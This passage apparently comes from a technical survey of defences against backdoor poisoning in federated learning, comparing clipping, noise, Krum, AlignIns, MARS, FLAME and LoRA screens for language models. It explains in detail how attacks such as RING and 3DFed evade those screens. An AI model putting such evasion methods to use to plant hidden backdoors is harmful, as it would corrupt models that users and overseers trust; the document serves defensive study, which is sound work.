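- They calculated certified accuracy on clean test images. To rule out a backdoor, the proof has to be applied to images that carry the trigger. A small mark in a corner probably wouldn't change a clean model's confidence much, but a strange or ambiguous input could.
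- The requirements grow very quickly with $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 3$, surviving one malicious client requires $F_A$ to be about 400 times $F_B$, or 99.75% confidence with two classes. Naseri and colleagues' results at that level are therefore almost entirely empirical.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method, avoids training so many models. The server averages the updates, then clips the weights of the resulting shared model and adds noise to them. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the one trained model, which vote on each input. If the vote is decisive enough and the trigger is below a certain size, the prediction would have been the same without the backdoor.

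The proof relies on the noise in every later round making the clean and poisoned models harder to tell apart. *CRFL* generally needs less noise than a strong privacy guarantee would, and its server does not need to inspect individual updates. But it makes much narrower assumptions, namely that all attackers act in the same single round and that the loss function is convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The experiments used logistic regression. Adding more noise during training made it possible to certify larger triggers but lowered accuracy, much as in the later method.

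### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Two per cent of clients may be a large number of phones. Sun and colleagues mention that a realistic mobile deployment might have ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. If 0.1% of ten million phones are malicious, the attacker controls 10,000 of them. With 1,000 phones per round, an average of one will be malicious, and it can move the mean update by at most $C/1000$. To match the 3.3% share in Sun and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker would need about 330,000 phones.

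*RoFL* (2021) makes a similar point, that an attacker is unlikely to control a large fraction of the clients round after round if the server selects them at random from a big pool. It also reports that, under a norm bound, attackers who trained honestly on poisoned data achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of attackers who manipulated their updates freely. This suggests that clipping removes much of the advantage of tampering with updates, although both attacks got stronger with more malicious clients per round.

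*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of the argument from realism. The researchers, two of them at Google, listed the kinds of attacker that a production system might plausibly face, designed stronger attacks, and tested them on three datasets against simple defences. They argued that earlier research was misleading about how much damage poisoning does in practice.

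Their analysis concentrates on untargeted poisoning, which they considered especially relevant to production systems. The result does not cover backdoors. An untargeted attacker has to overcome the honest clients on the task they are all training for, whereas a backdoor attacker only has to change the model's behaviour on a few inputs that honest clients may not care about.

The argument also depends on having many clients. If ten hospitals train a model together and one is malicious, the malicious share is already 10%, and random selection won't help if all ten take part in every round.

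Xie and colleagues name Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri as products that have used differentially private federated learning, which suggests that clipping and noise can work at scale. This doesn't show that either company relies on them to stop backdoors, and the paper doesn't document what the two products use in 2026. The protection would also depend on $\varepsilon$, because a value that is acceptable for privacy can be far too large to certify any robustness to poisoning.

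### Staying under the cap

The bound $fC/K$ applies only to a single round, and Sun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who plans for several rounds could beat their defence.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose the attacker shifts the model by $a$ in each round, and honest training undoes a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift. The shift then grows until the two effects balance, at

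$$x = \frac{a}{r}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.1$, the attacker's accumulated effect never exceeds 1. If honest training undoes only 1% of it per round ($r = 0.01$), the limit is 10. Clipping reduces $a$, but the attacker can often choose $r$. In the digit experiments, honest clients held correct examples of the targeted 7s, so $r$ was probably fairly high. An attacker who wants a low $r$ will pick inputs that honest clients rarely have, as in edge-case backdoors, or hide the backdoor in weights that they rarely change, as in Neurotoxin. Attackers who know every honest update in advance can do even better.

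Noise doesn't fully solve this either, because its random errors partly cancel over time while the attacker's pushes add up. Suppose the attacker shifts the model by 0.1 per round, honest training doesn't undo any of that shift, and the noise added each round has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the same direction. The total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the standard deviation of the total noise grows only with its square root. After 25 rounds both are 2.5, and after 100 rounds the shift is 10 and the noise is 5. The server could add more noise, but that would also make it harder for the model to learn from honest clients.

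This is consistent with the certificates from differential privacy, which count every round toward the total $\varepsilon$. With a fixed amount of noise per round, longer training increases $\varepsilon$ and weakens the certificate. Keeping $\varepsilon$ the same requires more noise per round.

### When clients add the noise

If the server adds the noise, clients must trust it with their updates, or at least with the sum of them. Clients who don't trust it can add the noise themselves, which protects their privacy better but lets a malicious client leave the noise out. Naseri and colleagues found that the backdoor was more successful when only the honest clients used local differential privacy than when nobody added noise.

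*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RING, an attack on this kind of system. Malicious clients add noise that looks genuine but cancels out when the server averages the updates. Each attacker draws a random vector and subtracts the group's mean. If three attackers draw 4, −1 and 3 for some weight, the mean is 2, so they add 2, −3 and 1. These values sum to zero, so the backdoor comes through the averaging undiluted.

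In the main experiments, the server selected 30 of 120 clients per round, and 20% were malicious. RING reached an average attack success rate of 90.3% against six defences, all of which examine the updates. That result mainly concerns how noise affects screening. Li and colleagues also measured what client-side noise achieves without screening, which bears directly on the case for perturbation.

On handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 5$, six attackers who added all the required noise still reached an ASR of 97%, and two reached 41%. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the six reached 77%, while accuracy fell to 79%. One reason is that the guarantee covered single training examples, so it offered little protection against attackers who had each poisoned hundreds of examples, half of their data.

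They then added noise at the server as well. Strengthening it lowered RING's attack success rate from 99.9% to 42%, but accuracy dropped from 88% to 11%, about what random guessing achieves with ten digits. Honest updates carried two layers of noise in this test and malicious ones effectively only one, so the result probably overstates how much accuracy is lost with server noise alone. Naseri and colleagues kept 78% accuracy on digits with only server noise, although their test had only one attacker per round.

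RING is a strong argument against relying on noise from clients, but a much weaker one against clipping and adding noise at the server. Li and colleagues point out that under central, client-level differential privacy, clients add no noise for an attacker to imitate. They chose not to use that design because their threat model includes a server that might snoop on the updates.

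## The case for finding and removing suspect updates

Clipping and noise leave a malicious client with some influence in every round it joins. If the server recognised the client's updates and gave them zero weight, it would remove that influence completely, however long training went on. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) makes this argument against methods that only reduce a client's influence.

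They also measured what perfect screening would achieve. They simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious, with CIFAR-10 images shuffled and dealt out evenly. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on a mean of 62% of triggered images across three attacks at two poisoning rates. When the server left out the four attackers, the figure fell to 2%, and the model labelled 86% of the triggered images correctly. The simulated server already knew which clients were malicious, which a real server would have to work out.

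### How Krum chooses an update

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client can move any average with fixed weights, including a plain average, as far as it likes. The server therefore needs a rule that responds to the updates it receives.

Two colluding attackers can defeat a server that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose seven clients each send a single number. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 100 and the other sends 17.5, which is then the average of all seven numbers. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 17.5.

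Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the largest number of malicious clients the server expects. Krum uses the update with the lowest score, and Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

With $f = 2$, each of the seven updates has three neighbours in its score:

| Update | Squared distances to all others | Krum score |
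|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.8 to 1.2 | 10,027 to 10,120 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Attacker, 17.5 | 8,168 | 807 |
| Attacker, 100 | 55,811 | 26,349 |

The update of 100 no longer affects the honest clients' scores, so it can't help the other malicious update. Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ averages the five honest clients' updates and returns exactly 1.0.

Krum requires $K > 2f + 2$. At most $f$ of an update's $K-f-2$ neighbours can be malicious, so at least $K-2f-2$ are honest, and the condition ensures that there is at least one. A malicious update therefore can't be selected by being close only to other malicious updates. With 20 clients, Krum can tolerate at most eight malicious ones.

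### What the theorem promises

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest clients send independent estimates of the same true gradient $g$. Let $s$ be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest estimate and $g$. Their theorem applies if $K > 2f+2$ and

$$\eta\, s < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(K - f + \frac{f(K-f-2) + f^2(K-f-1)}{K-2f-2}\right)}$$

Krum's average output then lies within $\eta s$ of $g$. It therefore points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so small steps tend to reduce the loss. With further assumptions about the loss and the learning rate, they proved that training reaches a region where the gradient is small.

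These conditions are demanding. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 9.5, so the true gradient must be more than nine times as long as the typical honest error. Clients can reduce that error by computing each gradient on more examples. But the gradient shrinks as training nears a flat region, where, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, malicious clients can exploit the noise in honest updates.

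Non-IID data breaks the assumption that all clients estimate the same gradient. The theorem also covers only the main task, so it puts no upper limit on the ASR. A model can reach a region with a small gradient and still contain a backdoor, because a change on a few rare inputs barely affects the average loss.

Multi-Krum had a weaker theoretical basis for years. The 2017 proof by Blanchard and colleagues covers a version that runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, and requires $K - m > 2f + 2$. With $K = 20$ clients and $f = 4$ attackers, the server can keep at most $m = 9$ updates. The usual version takes the $m$ updates with the lowest scores at once, and Blanchard and colleagues left its proof open.

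Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supply what they describe as the first proof that this version is robust. They measure the worst case over all possible sets of updates:

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert \text{output} - \text{honest mean} \rVert^2}{\text{mean squared distance of honest updates from their mean}}$$

For 20 clients, four attackers and $m = 16$, their formulas put Multi-Krum's $\kappa^*$ between 1.3 and 4.4. They count slightly more neighbours in each score than the 2017 rule does. Taking the square roots of these bounds shows that an attacker can push Multi-Krum's output at least 1.15 times the honest spread away from the honest mean, but never more than 2.1 times. No aggregation rule can guarantee a $\kappa^*$ below 0.33. Krum's upper bound on $\kappa^*$ is 7.8, which is consistent with practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum.

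This proof doesn't need IID data, but the error it permits grows in proportion to the spread of the honest clients' updates. An attacker can therefore cause more error when clients differ more.

### Malicious updates that look more central than honest ones

An attacker can use that room without looking unusual. Suppose honest updates scatter independently around their mean at a typical distance $s$. The average squared distance between two honest updates is $2s^2$, since each contributes its own scatter. An attacker who sends the honest mean plus a shift of length $b$ is at an average squared distance of only

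$$s^2 + b^2$$

from an honest update. With $s = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, that is 1.25 instead of 2. The attacker gets a better score than a typical honest client as long as the shift is shorter than $s$.

The attacker doesn't need to know the honest mean exactly. Four colluding clients could estimate it by training honestly on clean data and averaging their results. The error in this estimate adds about $s^2/4$ to the squared distance, bringing the total to 1.5, still well below 2. Non-IID data would make the estimate worse but would also increase the scatter.

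*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports this sort of failure with 3DFed, a 2023 attack that checks whether the server accepted its earlier updates and adapts. 3DFed also sends decoy updates that look more suspicious than the ones carrying the backdoor. Each round in the CIFAR-10 test had 16 honest and four malicious clients. Multi-Krum removed only the four attackers when they used a simple boosted attack. When they used 3DFed, it kept all four and removed a quarter of the honest clients. The attackers then made up a quarter of the resulting average, up from a fifth with no defence, and the ASR was 97%.

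This is a serious objection to screening by distance, but an update has other properties that the server can check.

### Screening by direction

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. FLAME, for example, clusters updates by their cosine similarity. AlignIns, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses direction in two tests.

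The server first computes the cosine similarity between each update and the current shared model. Xu and colleagues expect this similarity to differ between honest clients and clients that train on a backdoor as well as the main task.

The other test compares signs, meaning whether a client increased or decreased each weight. The server takes a majority vote over all clients for every weight. For each client, it then calculates what fraction of the largest 30% of changes agree with the majority. If a client's three largest changes are +0.9, −0.7 and −0.4, and the majority signs for those weights are plus, minus and plus, its agreement is two thirds. The server ignores smaller changes because their signs are mostly noise and could hide a real difference.

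For each test, the server subtracts the median across clients from each client's score and divides by the standard deviation. It excludes a client if either result is above 1 or below −1, so a client can be excluded for too much agreement as well as too little.

AlignIns then clips the remaining updates to their median length, which makes it a hybrid. Xu and colleagues tested its parts separately on CIFAR-10 against a simple backdoor attack. In the non-IID version, they divided the labels unevenly among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5, where smaller values give more uneven splits.

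| Parts of AlignIns in use | ASR, IID data | ASR, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine test only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both tests | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both tests and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

With IID data, the direction tests worked without clipping. Over the three attacks mentioned earlier, the full method had an average ASR of 2.2%, almost as good as perfect screening, while Multi-Krum's was 57%. With non-IID data, the two tests alone still let the backdoor work nearly half the time, so the method depended on clipping.

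Xu and colleagues suggest that clipping improves the detection of malicious updates, but it can't do so within a round, because the server clips only after deciding which clients to exclude. More likely, clipping weakens the malicious updates that weren't excluded, and the cleaner model then makes attackers easier to detect in later rounds. AlignIns is good evidence that an update's direction is useful, but for non-IID data it supports a combined defence much more than it supports direction tests alone.

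### Screening by behaviour

A backdoored model responds differently to certain inputs, so the server could test a client's model for this behaviour. It can rebuild that model by adding the client's update to the current shared model.

*Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) describes MASA, a direct test for backdoored models. The server uses its own clean dataset to train each rebuilt model to do worse at the main task, adds up the loss along the way, and excludes models whose loss develops abnormally. The server doesn't need to know the trigger, but it does need clean data suited to the task, which it may not have.

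MARS, Wan and colleagues' own defence, estimates behaviour from the weights alone. Ideally, the server would measure how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to an input. Wan and colleagues call this the neuron's backdoor energy. Let $F_j$ be the output of neuron $j$, $x$ a clean input and $x'$ the same input with the trigger. The server has neither $x$ nor $x'$, but the energy has an upper limit:

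$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert F_j(x) - F_j(x') \rvert \;\le\; L_j \cdot L_{\text{earlier layers}} \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

$L_j$ is the neuron's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The other two terms are the same for all neurons in one layer of one model, so MARS drops them and uses $L_j$, which the server can compute from the weights. (The term for earlier layers does differ from one client's model to another's, so comparing clients in this way is only an approximation.)

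The rest of the method works as follows:

1. The server keeps the highest 5% of energies in each layer of a client's model, since a backdoor probably uses only a few neurons.
2. It sorts the clients into two clusters according to how these values are distributed, ignoring which neurons they came from. Two attackers may have stored the same backdoor in different neurons.
3. If the clusters are nearly the same, it keeps everyone. Otherwise it discards the cluster with the higher energies.

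Wan and colleagues illustrate the second step with energies of (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2) for two backdoored models and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for a clean one. Euclidean distance puts the first backdoored model closer to the clean model (5.5) than to the other backdoored one (6.2). The Wasserstein distance, which compares lists of equal length in sorted order, puts it closer to the other backdoored model (0.4) than to the clean one (2.0).

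Against 3DFed on CIFAR-10, MARS caught every attacker, excluded no honest clients and reduced the ASR from 97% to 10%. A clean model would give about the same ASR if a tenth of the test images already belonged to the attacker's target class. MARS has no clipping step, so these results, unlike AlignIns's, come from screening alone. It also doesn't need an honest majority, and in one test it still worked when 95% of clients were malicious.

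That last advantage depends on attackers having higher energies than honest clients. When attackers trained their models to have low energy, MARS discarded almost all the honest clients. Wan and colleagues fixed this by trusting the larger cluster, which again requires an honest majority.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Bareilles and colleagues use a simple setup to show how far Multi-Krum can go wrong, and it also shows how the defence can discard an honest minority. Suppose ten clients each send one number, with $f = 2$. Six honest clients send 0, two honest clients with unusual data send −1, and two attackers send 0.99. The attackers score 4.9 and the unusual clients score 5.0. Multi-Krum with $m = 8$ keeps the eight lowest scores, so it discards the two unusual clients and keeps the attackers. Its output is +0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The plain average of all ten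 numbers is almost exactly 0, so the defence doubles the error in this case.

Experiments also show honest clients being excluded, though with a smaller effect on accuracy. When Wan and colleagues tested the simple boosted attack on CIFAR-10, FLAME caught all four attackers but also excluded five of the 16 honest clients per round. Its main-task accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 85.2% for MARS.

AlignIns probably also excludes many honest clients. If honest clients' test results followed a bell curve, a limit of one standard deviation would reject about 32% of these clients on each test, and about 53% would fail at least one of two independent tests. Even so, with IID data and no attack, its accuracy was within a percentage point of plain averaging.

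Accuracy can stay high when a defence excludes honest clients, because others with similar data can stand in for them, but it is a poor measure of harm to a minority. If only one hospital has images from a certain scanner, and those images make up 1% of the test set, a model that fails on all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. The share of honest clients excluded can also hide this harm. With 43 honest clients, excluding one per round gives a rate of 2.3%, whether it is a different client each time or the same one throughout training.

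The best reply from defenders of screening is to use a better signal. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, MARS excluded no honest clients in eight of nine combinations of dataset and attack, and under 4% in the ninth. But these splits mostly change the mix of labels in each client's data. They don't create a client whose images look different from everyone else's, so the results don't show how MARS would treat the hospital with the unusual scanner.

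### When the trigger is in text

Screening by distance also works poorly against text backdoors, which change the weights only slightly. *Fed-FA*, a 2023 method for language tasks, therefore tries to estimate how much the clients' data differ instead of measuring the distance between their updates.

*Fed-FA* combines the updates with Hessians, which describe how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. A small change to a sensitive weight may reflect a bigger difference in the data than a large change to an insensitive one. Computing a client's Hessian would normally require the client's data, so the server generates synthetic data to use instead. *Fed-FA* reports better results than every distance-based method in its comparison, but its estimate depends on how well the synthetic data represent the real data.

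Screening large language models differs in one important way. Clients often fine-tune them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which sets the size of the small matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and $r = 8$, a client sends about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Three methods from 2026 look for signs of a backdoor in these smaller updates.

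*FedGraph* treats each client's update as a point in a network and describes the client by how many connections it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between other clients, and how close it is to all of them. The server then clusters clients by these three measures instead of looking for outliers among thousands of weights. *FedGraph* reports an attack success rate below 10% and an average detection accuracy of 95.5%, with 2.33% of honest clients wrongly excluded. The method assumes that attackers occupy a different position in the network from honest clients, and clustering alone can't determine which group is malicious.

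In *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the server uses a small classifier to decide whether a LoRA update is malicious. The defence works at the level of individual training steps and whole clients, with a further "shadow" level. Tao and colleagues report that it still works when a high proportion of clients are malicious, which makes sense because it doesn't rely on a majority vote. However, the classifier depends on the examples it was trained on, so it may miss a backdoor that changes the updates in an unfamiliar way.

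Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, take yet another approach. Clients first report only which LoRA weights they changed most, without the values. If each client lists $q$ positions in a set $S_i$, the server measures how much two clients overlap by

$$\frac{\lvert S_i \cap S_j \rvert}{q}$$

One defence clusters clients by the overlap in which weights they change, and flags any cluster, other than the largest, whose members are unusually similar. Attackers who share a trigger are expected to change many of the same weights, while honest clients with varied data should overlap less. The screen needs only the positions of the changed weights, so accepted clients then send their full updates through secure aggregation.

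The differences in overlap can be small. In one test on the Llama-3.2-3B language model, nine attackers overlapped with one another by 28–41%, honest clients with one another by 24–33%, and attackers with honest clients by 20–29%. Even so, detection accuracy was between 98.2% and 100% across four kinds of text trigger and two classification datasets, with six attackers among 30 clients.

Non-IID data reduced IndexGuard's detection accuracy only slightly. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, a very uneven split, accuracy was 97.2% for the hardest trigger, which used rare words, or fewer than one mistake per 30 clients. IndexGuard also kept the ASR low throughout training of both BERT and Llama-2-7B. Main-task accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% on one task and from 69.0% to 65.1% on the other. Dogani and colleagues attributed this drop to losing the malicious clients' data, most of which was clean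 because attackers in these tests usually poisoned only 5% of their examples.

IndexGuard assumes an honest majority, a common arrangement of LoRA weights, and attackers with similar triggers. Dogani and colleagues defend the last assumption by showing that mixed triggers weaken the attack. With three attackers among ten clients, a shared trigger reached an ASR of nearly 99% after nine rounds, while three different triggers averaged 33% after ten. But an honest minority with similar specialist data could form a small, tight cluster, which the server might mistake for a group of attackers.

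IndexGuard also depends on clients reporting their positions truthfully. When attackers mixed in positions typical of honest clients, its score for ranking malicious clients above honest ones fell as low as 0.55, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The backdoor in that test would have reached an ASR of 55% after ten rounds without a defence. Dogani and colleagues propose making clients prove cryptographically that their reports match their updates, which would prevent false reports but give each client more work.

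## The case for combining the two

On non-IID data, AlignIns stopped the backdoor only when the server also clipped the updates that passed its direction tests. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) had already argued more generally, in *DeepSight*, that using screening and clipping together puts the attacker in a dilemma.

An attacker who controls a client decides how much of its training data to poison. Poisoning a lot of it teaches the client's model the backdoor well, but also moves its weights away from those of honest clients, making the model easier to screen out. If the attacker poisons only a little, the model looks ordinary but learns the backdoor weakly, and the honest majority outweighs it in the average. The attacker could compensate by scaling up the model's update, but clipping prevents this.

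The argument holds only if no level of poisoning is both mild enough to pass the screen and strong enough to survive the averaging. An attacker needs to find only one such level to get past both defences. FLAME, the best-known hybrid, adds noise as a further step to counter attackers who do.

### FLAME step by step

In each round, the server receives updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ from $n$ clients and does the following:

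1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients, which is one minus their cosine similarity.
2. It runs the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on these distances with a minimum cluster size of $n/2+1$. It admits the $L$ clients in the resulting cluster and rejects the rest.
3. It sets the clipping bound $S$ to the median length of all $n$ updates, including the rejected ones.
4. It shortens any admitted update that is longer than $S$.
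5. It averages the admitted updates with equal weights.
6. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every weight.

As a formula, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l\ \text{admitted}} \Delta_l \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_l\rVert_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}\big(0, (\lambda S)^2 I\big)$$

The clustering is meant to catch attackers who train heavily on the backdoor, which makes their models point in a different direction from the honest ones. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points and labels everything outside them as outliers. It builds the groups by joining the closest points first, then selects the most stable one. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients (at least 51 of 100), so there can be only one.

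Earlier defences split the clients into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this removes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also send some random models as decoys, so that the split isolates the decoys and leaves the backdoored models with the honest ones. FLAME avoids this because it doesn't need the malicious models to resemble one another.

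Anyone implementing FLAME has to decide whether this step compares updates or whole models, because the paper is ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues say that boosting an update doesn't affect the cosine distances. This is true when the server compares updates, as in Kim and colleagues' version, but FLAME's published algorithm compares whole models. If the current model is (10, 0) and an attacker's update is (0, 1), the attacker's model is (10, 1), about 6 degrees from the current one. Boosting the update tenfold makes the attacker's model (10, 10), which is 45 degrees away.

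Clipping counters boosted updates that point in an ordinary direction. The clipping bound has to shrink during training because honest updates get shorter. In tests on network traffic, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A fixed bound of 10 let the backdoor succeed every time once at least 35% of the attackers' data was poisoned. Setting the bound to the median update length kept the attack success rate at zero and main-task accuracy high.

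Including the rejected updates in the median protects the clipping bound from screening errors. Suppose six honest clients send updates of length 1 and five attackers send updates of length 5. The median of all eleven is 1. If the screen wrongly admitted the five attackers and only one honest client, the median of those six would be 5, and clipping would not shrink the attackers' updates. Kim and colleagues' formula for FLAME uses the median of only the admitted updates, so it lacks this protection.

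Noise is meant to counter malicious updates that resemble honest ones in both direction and length. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the screen will miss these updates. They designed it to remove only the models that would do the most damage, because a stricter screen would also exclude more honest clients.

### Why screening first might allow less noise

Nguyen and colleagues argue that less noise is enough if the server has already dealt with the most harmful updates. Their proof covers a linear model, whose output for an input $x$ is

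$$w \cdot x = \lVert w\rVert\, \lVert x\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. An attacker can change this output a great deal by lengthening $w$ or by turning it. Clipping limits the length and clustering limits the turn, so the remaining malicious models differ less from honest ones and the noise has a smaller difference to hide. They had no proof for neural networks and tested the idea instead.

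The test used traffic from smart-home and office devices. The model had to detect malicious traffic, and the attackers wanted it to let Mirai malware traffic through. Each round had 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. The server added a fixed amount of noise, with or without the other steps. Each cell gives the ASR, then the main-task accuracy.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise only | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
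|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a noise level of 0.10, where the model's accuracy was barely above 50%. With clustering and clipping added, the attack success rate was zero at a noise level of 0.01, and the model lost no accuracy.

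This supports the claim that screening reduces the need for noise, but it doesn't show that any noise is needed after screening. The ASR was already zero at the lowest noise level in the comparison, which didn't include zero noise. If the clustering had removed all 40 attackers, there would have been no malicious updates left for the noise to counter.

### FLAME's results when it was new

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments used small models that predate the current generation: a recurrent network with about 20 million weights to predict words in Reddit posts, a reduced ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 images, and a recurrent network with about half a million weights for network traffic. The main attack was constrain-and-scale, in which attackers train the backdoored model to stay close to the current shared model, then scale up the update as far as they think the defence will allow. The cells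 again give ASR and accuracy.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 78.9% | 14.8% / 82.3% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

(Predicting the next word is hard, so 22.7% was the accuracy on Reddit even without an attack.)

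FLAME clearly beat both single-family defences here. It also reduced the attack success rate of three other attacks on CIFAR-10: from 93.8% to 3.2% when the attackers split the trigger among themselves, from 42.8% to 4.0% for an edge-case backdoor, and from 56.1% to 0.5% for an attack that kept its updates within a set distance of the current model.

In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than 0.4% under constrain-and-scale, but it fell from 84.3% to 79.3% under the edge-case attack and from 68.8% to 65.1% under the distance-limited one. When the attackers split the trigger, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 76.2%. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless state that accuracy fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments.

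The screen excluded many honest clients, though average accuracy hardly fell. The researchers' "true positive rate" is easy to misread because they define it as the share of excluded clients who were malicious, which is usually called precision. It was 22.2% on Reddit, 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.5% on network traffic, so nearly four in five of the clients excluded on Reddit were honest.

The best evidence for combining the steps comes from cases where the screen failed. On CIFAR-10, about one in seven admitted models was malicious, but the ASR was still zero. When each client's images came entirely from one class, the screen no longer detected the malicious models, but the ASR stayed at zero and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. In one of the FLAME paper's adaptive tests, the backdoor worked every time with clustering alone and never with the full defence. The paper attributes this to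 the noise, but clipping was also active in these tests, so either step could be responsible.

Other researchers have sometimes tested only part of FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers studying backdoors in graph neural networks claimed in a paper to have bypassed FLAME, but had implemented only its clustering. Those researchers later corrected the claim.

Combining clustering, clipping and noise doesn't guarantee a good defence. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simple combination on CIFAR-10, with two-way clustering, a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and fixed noise of 0.01. The attack success rate was 51.9% and accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME in the same setting. FLAME's advantage therefore came largely from adapting its steps to each round's updates. However, FLAME failed when more than half the clients were malicious.

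### What the noise level implies

FLAME's noise comes from the standard formula for Gaussian noise in differential privacy:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The sensitivity is the largest change that one person's or client's data can make to the output. Nguyen and colleagues set it to the clipping bound $S$. Since $\sigma = \lambda S$, the bound cancels out, which leaves

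$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

For images and text they used $\lambda = 0.001$, as Kim and colleagues did for next-word prediction. With the common choice of $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the square root is 4.84 and $\varepsilon$ is about 4,845. An appendix to the FLAME paper gives similar values of 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. For network traffic, with $\lambda = 0.01$, it gives 395. The appendix describes these as standard parameters, but even an $\varepsilon$ of 10 offers little guarantee of privacy.

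FLAME's formal argument works only if $\varepsilon$ is small. It treats the clean and the poisoned training data as neighbouring datasets. Differential privacy would then make the resulting models nearly indistinguishable, so the poisoned one couldn't contain a working backdoor. But at $\varepsilon = 4{,}845$, the probability of a backdoor can differ between clean and poisoned training by a factor of $e^{4845}$, or about $10^{2104}$. A backdoor with a probability of one in $10^{2000}$ after clean training could be certain after poisoned training without violating the bound.

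Even 4,845 is too low, because the proof of the standard formula applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Rényi differential privacy, a later way of measuring privacy loss, works at any noise level. In the form that Li, Yan and Liu (2025), in *SelectiveShield*, use, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $z$ times the sensitivity gives, for any $\alpha > 1$,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{2z^2} + \ln\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha} - \frac{\ln\delta + \ln\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

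With $z = 0.001$, the first term alone is more than 500,000. The best $\alpha$ is about 1.005, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 505,000.

One client's update can change which clients the server admits to the cluster, and the averages of two different groups of clipped updates can differ by as much as $2S$. If the server always admitted the same $L$ clients and used the same bound, $S$ would overstate the sensitivity, because removing one client's contribution would change the average by at most $S/L$. Even then, with 60 admitted clients, the standard formula would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 81 and the Rényi version a little over 200, and neither value would support the argument.

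These figures cover only one round and one client. Even so, they are far above $\varepsilon = 3$, where Xie and colleagues' certificates already cover very little. The noise may still help in practice, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Independent noise of $\lambda S$ in each of $d$ weights has a total length of about $\lambda S\sqrt{d}$. For the Reddit model, with 20 million weights, this is about $4.5S$, several times the length of a typical update, so the noise may disrupt a backdoor that depends on many small, precise changes. But the noise is spread over all directions and is typically only a thousandth of $S$ along any one of them, so it can't cancel a consistent push towards the backdoor.

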